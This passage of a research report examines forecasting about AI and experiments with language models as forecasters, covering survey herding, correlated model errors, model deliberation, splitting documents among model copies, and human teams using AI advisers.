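The benchmark forecasts were much better than those from the 2022 tournament or LEAP, and some were too high while others were too low. This is some evidence that people who follow AI closely, and expect it to move fast, forecast the next year well. But the results give no reason to trust their longer-range views, since respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

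Shared culture may explain the error about public concern. These respondents were unusually worried about AI and assumed that the public would soon share their worry, much as the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Part of the error in the revenue forecasts came from the survey itself, which gave the companies' current annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI that was four months old. The correct total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same multiple of the correct total would have been about $22 billion. By that estimate, the outdated figure accounts for roughly two fifths of the error, which forecasters who relied on it shared without consulting each other. Epoch AI attributes most of the error to revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, when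 many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

### Why forecasts move together between waves

When the average of a survey shifts, the respondents may all have reacted to the same evidence, or they may have followed the changing opinion around them. The shift between 2022 and 2023 looks like a single revision of how fast AI is moving. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93, both drops of about 35%. Forecast dates for AI to be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average, which is about what the same proportion implies for a task six years away.

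The respondents had good reason to revise their views, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys. Two public letters warning about AI, signed by prominent researchers, also appeared in those months. The survey did not ask for reasons, so its results do not show whether respondents changed their answers because of GPT-4's abilities or because a famous colleague had signed a letter.

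In summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP asked about AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is "the technology of the century", like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If the two groups had only moved towards each other, the experts' average would have fallen, so something outside the panel must have moved both. It could have been new AI systems or the mood of public debate. Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages. About 15% of forecasters moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, so news that everyone saw did not push everyone the same way.

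A long series of shifts in one direction would suggest a different problem, that forecasters may have anchored on their old views and reacted too little to each piece of news. A forecaster who gives news its proper weight cannot predict which way their next revision will go. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. Even if such dates keep moving earlier, three or four surprises in a row could produce the same pattern by chance, and there are not yet enough survey waves to tell which explanation is right.

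The timing of answers can also help distinguish a response to news from imitation. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the AI Digest survey was open, and Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this makes it possible to compare forecasts from before and after. A sudden jump on the day of an announcement, among people who had not seen one another's forecasts, would suggest a response to the news. A slow drift over the following weeks, as commentators gave their opinions, would be more consistent with imitation, though some people take longer to read about a new model.

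LEAP could run the most direct test of herding with little extra effort. Before the next repeated question, FRI could show the panel's previous median to a random half of the panellists and nothing to the others. If the half who saw it gave forecasts closer to the median, the difference between the groups would measure how strongly panellists follow the panel. Short-range questions in the same wave would show whether following it made them more accurate. FRI already collects written reasons, so it could also count how many of the panellists who changed their forecasts cited a new fact and how many cited only other people's opinions.

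## Experiments with AI models as forecasters

Researchers studying human forecasters rarely know exactly what each person had read before the first estimate, and they can't run the same discussion twice. They can do both with large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer forecasting questions. An experimenter can give three models the same documents or different ones, use three copies of one model, show or hide the others' estimates, and repeat the discussion with a single change. Models have no careers that an unusual forecast could damage, so if their forecasts converge, concern for reputation is not the reason.

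### How alike the models' errors are

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Each model saw only the question and its background text. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, so by the effective-number formula the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also gave probabilities that were too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the correlation does not reflect this shared bias.

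Chance in the outcomes inflates the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors. The Metaculus crowd's average squared error on these questions was 0.084. If the crowd forecast as well as the evidence allowed, all of that error came from chance, which would then account for about half of each model's error variance of roughly 0.16. Two models with completely unrelated mistakes would still show a correlation of about 0.5. With chance removed, the models' errors would correlate at about 0.5, and the three models would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters. The crowd was surely not perfect, so the best estimate probably lies between 1.2 and 1.5.

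Later models have replaced all three. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five newer ones on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and an open model with extra training on forecasting questions differed more. Aitchison and colleagues then tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models. Without Grok 4, the best team scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the rest of the team could replace either of them. The teams were chosen and scored on the same 113 questions, so the reported gains are probably too high. Aitchison and colleagues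 measured how far forecasts differed but did not report an error correlation to compare with 0.77.

More accurate AI models may make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they are more likely to pick the same wrong answer if both are accurate overall or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern among ten models that judged other systems' answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the correlation was stronger among the most accurate models.

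One cause of correlated errors may be a late stage of training in which developers push a model towards the answers people prefer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of the same model before and after this stage, using quiz questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. The training also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, even as it made combining copies less useful. Errors still had a correlation of 0.40 between models from different families. These were small open models answering quiz questions, and the figures may not hold for forecasts by the strongest systems.

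### Letting models discuss their forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether discussion improves AI models' forecasts. Each model in a group of three forecast 202 Metaculus questions alone, then read the other two models' forecasts and reasons and forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others three copies of one of them. The researchers also condensed human forecasters' comments on each question into three pieces of information, and gave each model either one piece or all three. The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

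| Models | Information | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | One piece each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three different models | All pieces | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three copies of one model | One piece each | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Three copies of one model | All pieces | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Discussion slightly improved the forecasts of mixed groups but not those of copies. Only the change in the second row was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would narrowly miss the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that suits four tests. The gain is about as large as raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%.

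The experiment is a weak test of pooling because the information was of little use. Models that had all three pieces forecast no better than models that had none.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports larger gains from repeating a human experiment with AI models. Navajas had earlier found that averaging the answers of a few small discussion groups was more accurate than averaging thousands of individual answers. In the new version, three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds, with instructions to seek consensus. When they estimated the number of discs in a jar from a photograph, the squared error of their consensus (on a logarithmic scale) was 16% lower than that of the average of their first answers. Showing the models one another's estimates without discussion helped less.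 Groups of three copies of the same model again gained nothing.

The mixed groups also forecast 44 group winners and match results at the 2026 football World Cup. The average of four groups' answers beat the average of the 12 separate forecasts on 31 of the 44. The groups' average was about as accurate as the prices on Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on events, although the models' training data ended by July 2025 and they could not search the web. With only 44 events, a modest difference from the market could easily have gone unnoticed.

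Discussion may have helped the mixed groups mainly because the weaker models moved towards the strongest, rather than because the models pooled what each had learned in training. Google's model alone was more accurate than the mixed groups on both the jars and the football. Moving towards the strongest model would be justified deference, and it would depend on that model holding its position. Copies of one model cannot gain in this way, because none is better than the others. Organisers could not have just used Google's model alone, because Anthropic's did best on a third task, judging research papers, and nobody could have known the ranking beforehand.

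### Giving each model different documents

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Yuante Li and colleagues gave three copies of one model, GPT-5.4 mini, real documents to pool. They collected up to 20 documents on each of 250 Polymarket questions. All three copies read the half that best matched the question, and the researchers divided the other half among them. Each copy made a forecast and wrote an argument citing its documents. Each then read the other copies' arguments and cited documents in full, but not their forecasts, and made a new forecast. The researchers repeated the test on 231 questions from another collection, FutureX. The table gives Brier scores for the average of the three final forecasts.

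| What the copies read and exchanged | Polymarket questions | FutureX questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, exchanging numbers and arguments | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same documents, exchanging arguments only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Split documents, exchanging arguments only | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Split documents, exchanging numbers only | 0.1687 | Not reported |
| Split documents, no exchange | 0.1698 | Not reported |
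| The overall frequency of "yes", given on every question | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

When all the copies read the same documents and saw one another's numbers, one round of discussion removed about three quarters of their disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. They can't have converged by pooling information from different documents, although one copy's argument may have pointed out something another had overlooked. Their forecasts after discussion were less accurate than giving the overall frequency of "yes" as the forecast for every question, though nobody knew that frequency in advance. When the documents were split among the copies, the forecasts converged far less and were more accurate on both sets.

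On the Polymarket questions, hiding the numbers helped as much as splitting the documents, which suggests that the copies had been anchoring on one another's forecasts. On the FutureX questions, hiding them made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit of splitting with a simple model in which each document adds an independent error and a forecaster averages everything it reads. The correlation between two forecasters' errors equals the proportion of their reading they have in common, here 75%. But the same model implies that splitting should make the team's forecast worse if the forecasters don't talk. Averaging the split team's forecasts gives each public document three times the weight of a private one, which makes the error variance 25% higher than if everyone had read all 20. In practice the split team did well even when its members didn't talk.

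A better explanation is that the copies don't weigh documents evenly, so one vivid document can mislead all of them. One question was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "Nervous" during a television appearance, which she didn't. The copies that read everything forecast 68%, because an interview transcript showed her using the word. When the documents were split among the copies, their first forecasts were 68%, 72% and 22%. The third copy argued that people seldom say any particular word in a short appearance, and the others lowered their forecasts to 28% and 24%.

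Splitting the documents among the copies can't supply evidence that none of the documents contains. Another question was whether the American football player Jaelan Phillips would change teams before a deadline. None of the documents mentioned a possible trade, and after discussion the copies' forecasts went from 18%, 18% and 27% to 12%, 14% and 14%. He was traded, so the discussion had made the forecasts more alike and less accurate. The same might happen on a panel where nobody has decisive evidence about an unprecedented event.

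Part of the advantage also disappears after a simple correction. The copies tended to put probabilities too high, so the researchers moved every forecast towards 30%. On the Polymarket questions, this improved the scores to 0.1650 for copies with identical documents and 0.1575 for copies with split documents. The gap between them was no longer statistically significant on Polymarket or FutureX. Splitting the documents might matter more for an unprecedented event, where nobody knows which number to move the forecasts towards, but no experiment has tested this.

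The two document experiments don't contradict each other, since Schneider and Schramm found that their information made no difference to accuracy. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that researchers report how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps.

### People who consult the same models

If the members of a team all ask the same model for advice, its errors may become theirs. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those of three models, but mostly because the models' forecasts and the crowd's later ones were both closer to what eventually happened. After allowing for this, the crowd moved about 2% of the way towards the models (95% interval −3% to 7%). The test would have detected a true effect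 of 2% only 23% of the time, so it can't rule out an effect of that size.

The timing also weakens the result. The second forecast for each question was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The three models used to represent AI advice did not exist yet, so hardly anyone on Metaculus could have consulted the systems whose influence the test is meant to measure.

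Spiro also compared the crowd's errors with the models' errors across five topics. Before ChatGPT, the two were strongly correlated (0.87), and Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from human writing. If so, a model will often confirm the mistake a person was about to make. But five topics are very few, and a surprising outcome makes both the crowd and the models look wrong in the same direction.

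Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people with a newer model, GPT-5, in predicting the results of 43 social science survey experiments, and found that their errors correlated at 0.22. When GPT-5 was instructed to argue against the obvious answer, the correlation fell to −0.34 and the model's squared error rose by about a quarter. Yet the best cautious combination of human and model forecasts then beat the human forecasts by 6%, compared with 3% under the ordinary instructions. On a second set of questions, from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, Byun and Wilder report a correlation of 0.96. This figure is hard to trust because the human squared error there is 0.514, about twice what answering 50% every time would give.

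#### Teams with an AI adviser

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot with 26 three-person teams, 14 of which could use an AI model. Each team discussed ten Polymarket questions, and each member entered their own forecast. Afterwards, Ming sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
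|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The models alone | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket prices | – | 0.035 |

The nine people in the fourth row did very well, but they were also more curious and intellectually humble than the others, so the pilot can't show whether their method or their character made the difference. The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, hardly better than the people without it and much worse than the models alone. Those who used the model to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Ming reports no measure of whether teammates' errors became more alike, which matters most for herding.

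Other research suggests that AI advice can make people's judgments more alike. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes work in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd less so, the same pattern that Da and Huang found on Estimize when users could see others' forecasts. After ChatGPT's release, investors' orders for shares in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided, according to research cited in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026). Investors may have been relying on the same few models, though markets also changed in other ways in those years.

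*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports experiments in which people advised by a small panel of AIs were more accurate than people advised by one, but larger panels brought no further gain. People relied too much on the panel when it agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. A forecaster who gets 5% from each of three models will probably feel that three advisers have confirmed the number, though the three may be worth little more than one.

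### From models to people

The arithmetic of shared evidence is the same for people and models, so the organiser of a human team could copy the split-document design by giving each member some reading that the others don't get.

It is much less certain that people would then share what they had read. The software required each model to cite its documents and gave the other models the full text of every document cited. In Stasser and Titus's experiments, students who each held part of the evidence mostly failed to pool it.

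The experiments may also understate how much people differ from one another. Three copies of a model have identical knowledge, and even models from rival companies have learned from much of the same text, whereas colleagues have different careers and memories. In the geopolitical tournaments, teammates' errors were only slightly more correlated than those of people on different teams.

Models have no rank or reputation to protect, so these experiments leave out some of the strongest reasons people have to agree. How readily a model agrees depends partly on its instructions. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told their models to seek consensus, while Li and colleagues told theirs not to converge for the sake of agreement. An experimenter could vary that instruction and measure how much seeking agreement reduces accuracy, which is hard to do with employees whose manager is present.

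All the forecasts in these experiments concerned events that resolved within months or a few years, so none of them shows how well models forecast unprecedented events. Researchers could still put a question about human extinction to a team of models many times, distributing the documents differently each time. If the answer ranged from 1% to 20% depending on which model read which documents first, a single panel's agreement on 5% would be weak evidence for that figure. If the answer stayed near 5%, the models could all share the same mistake.
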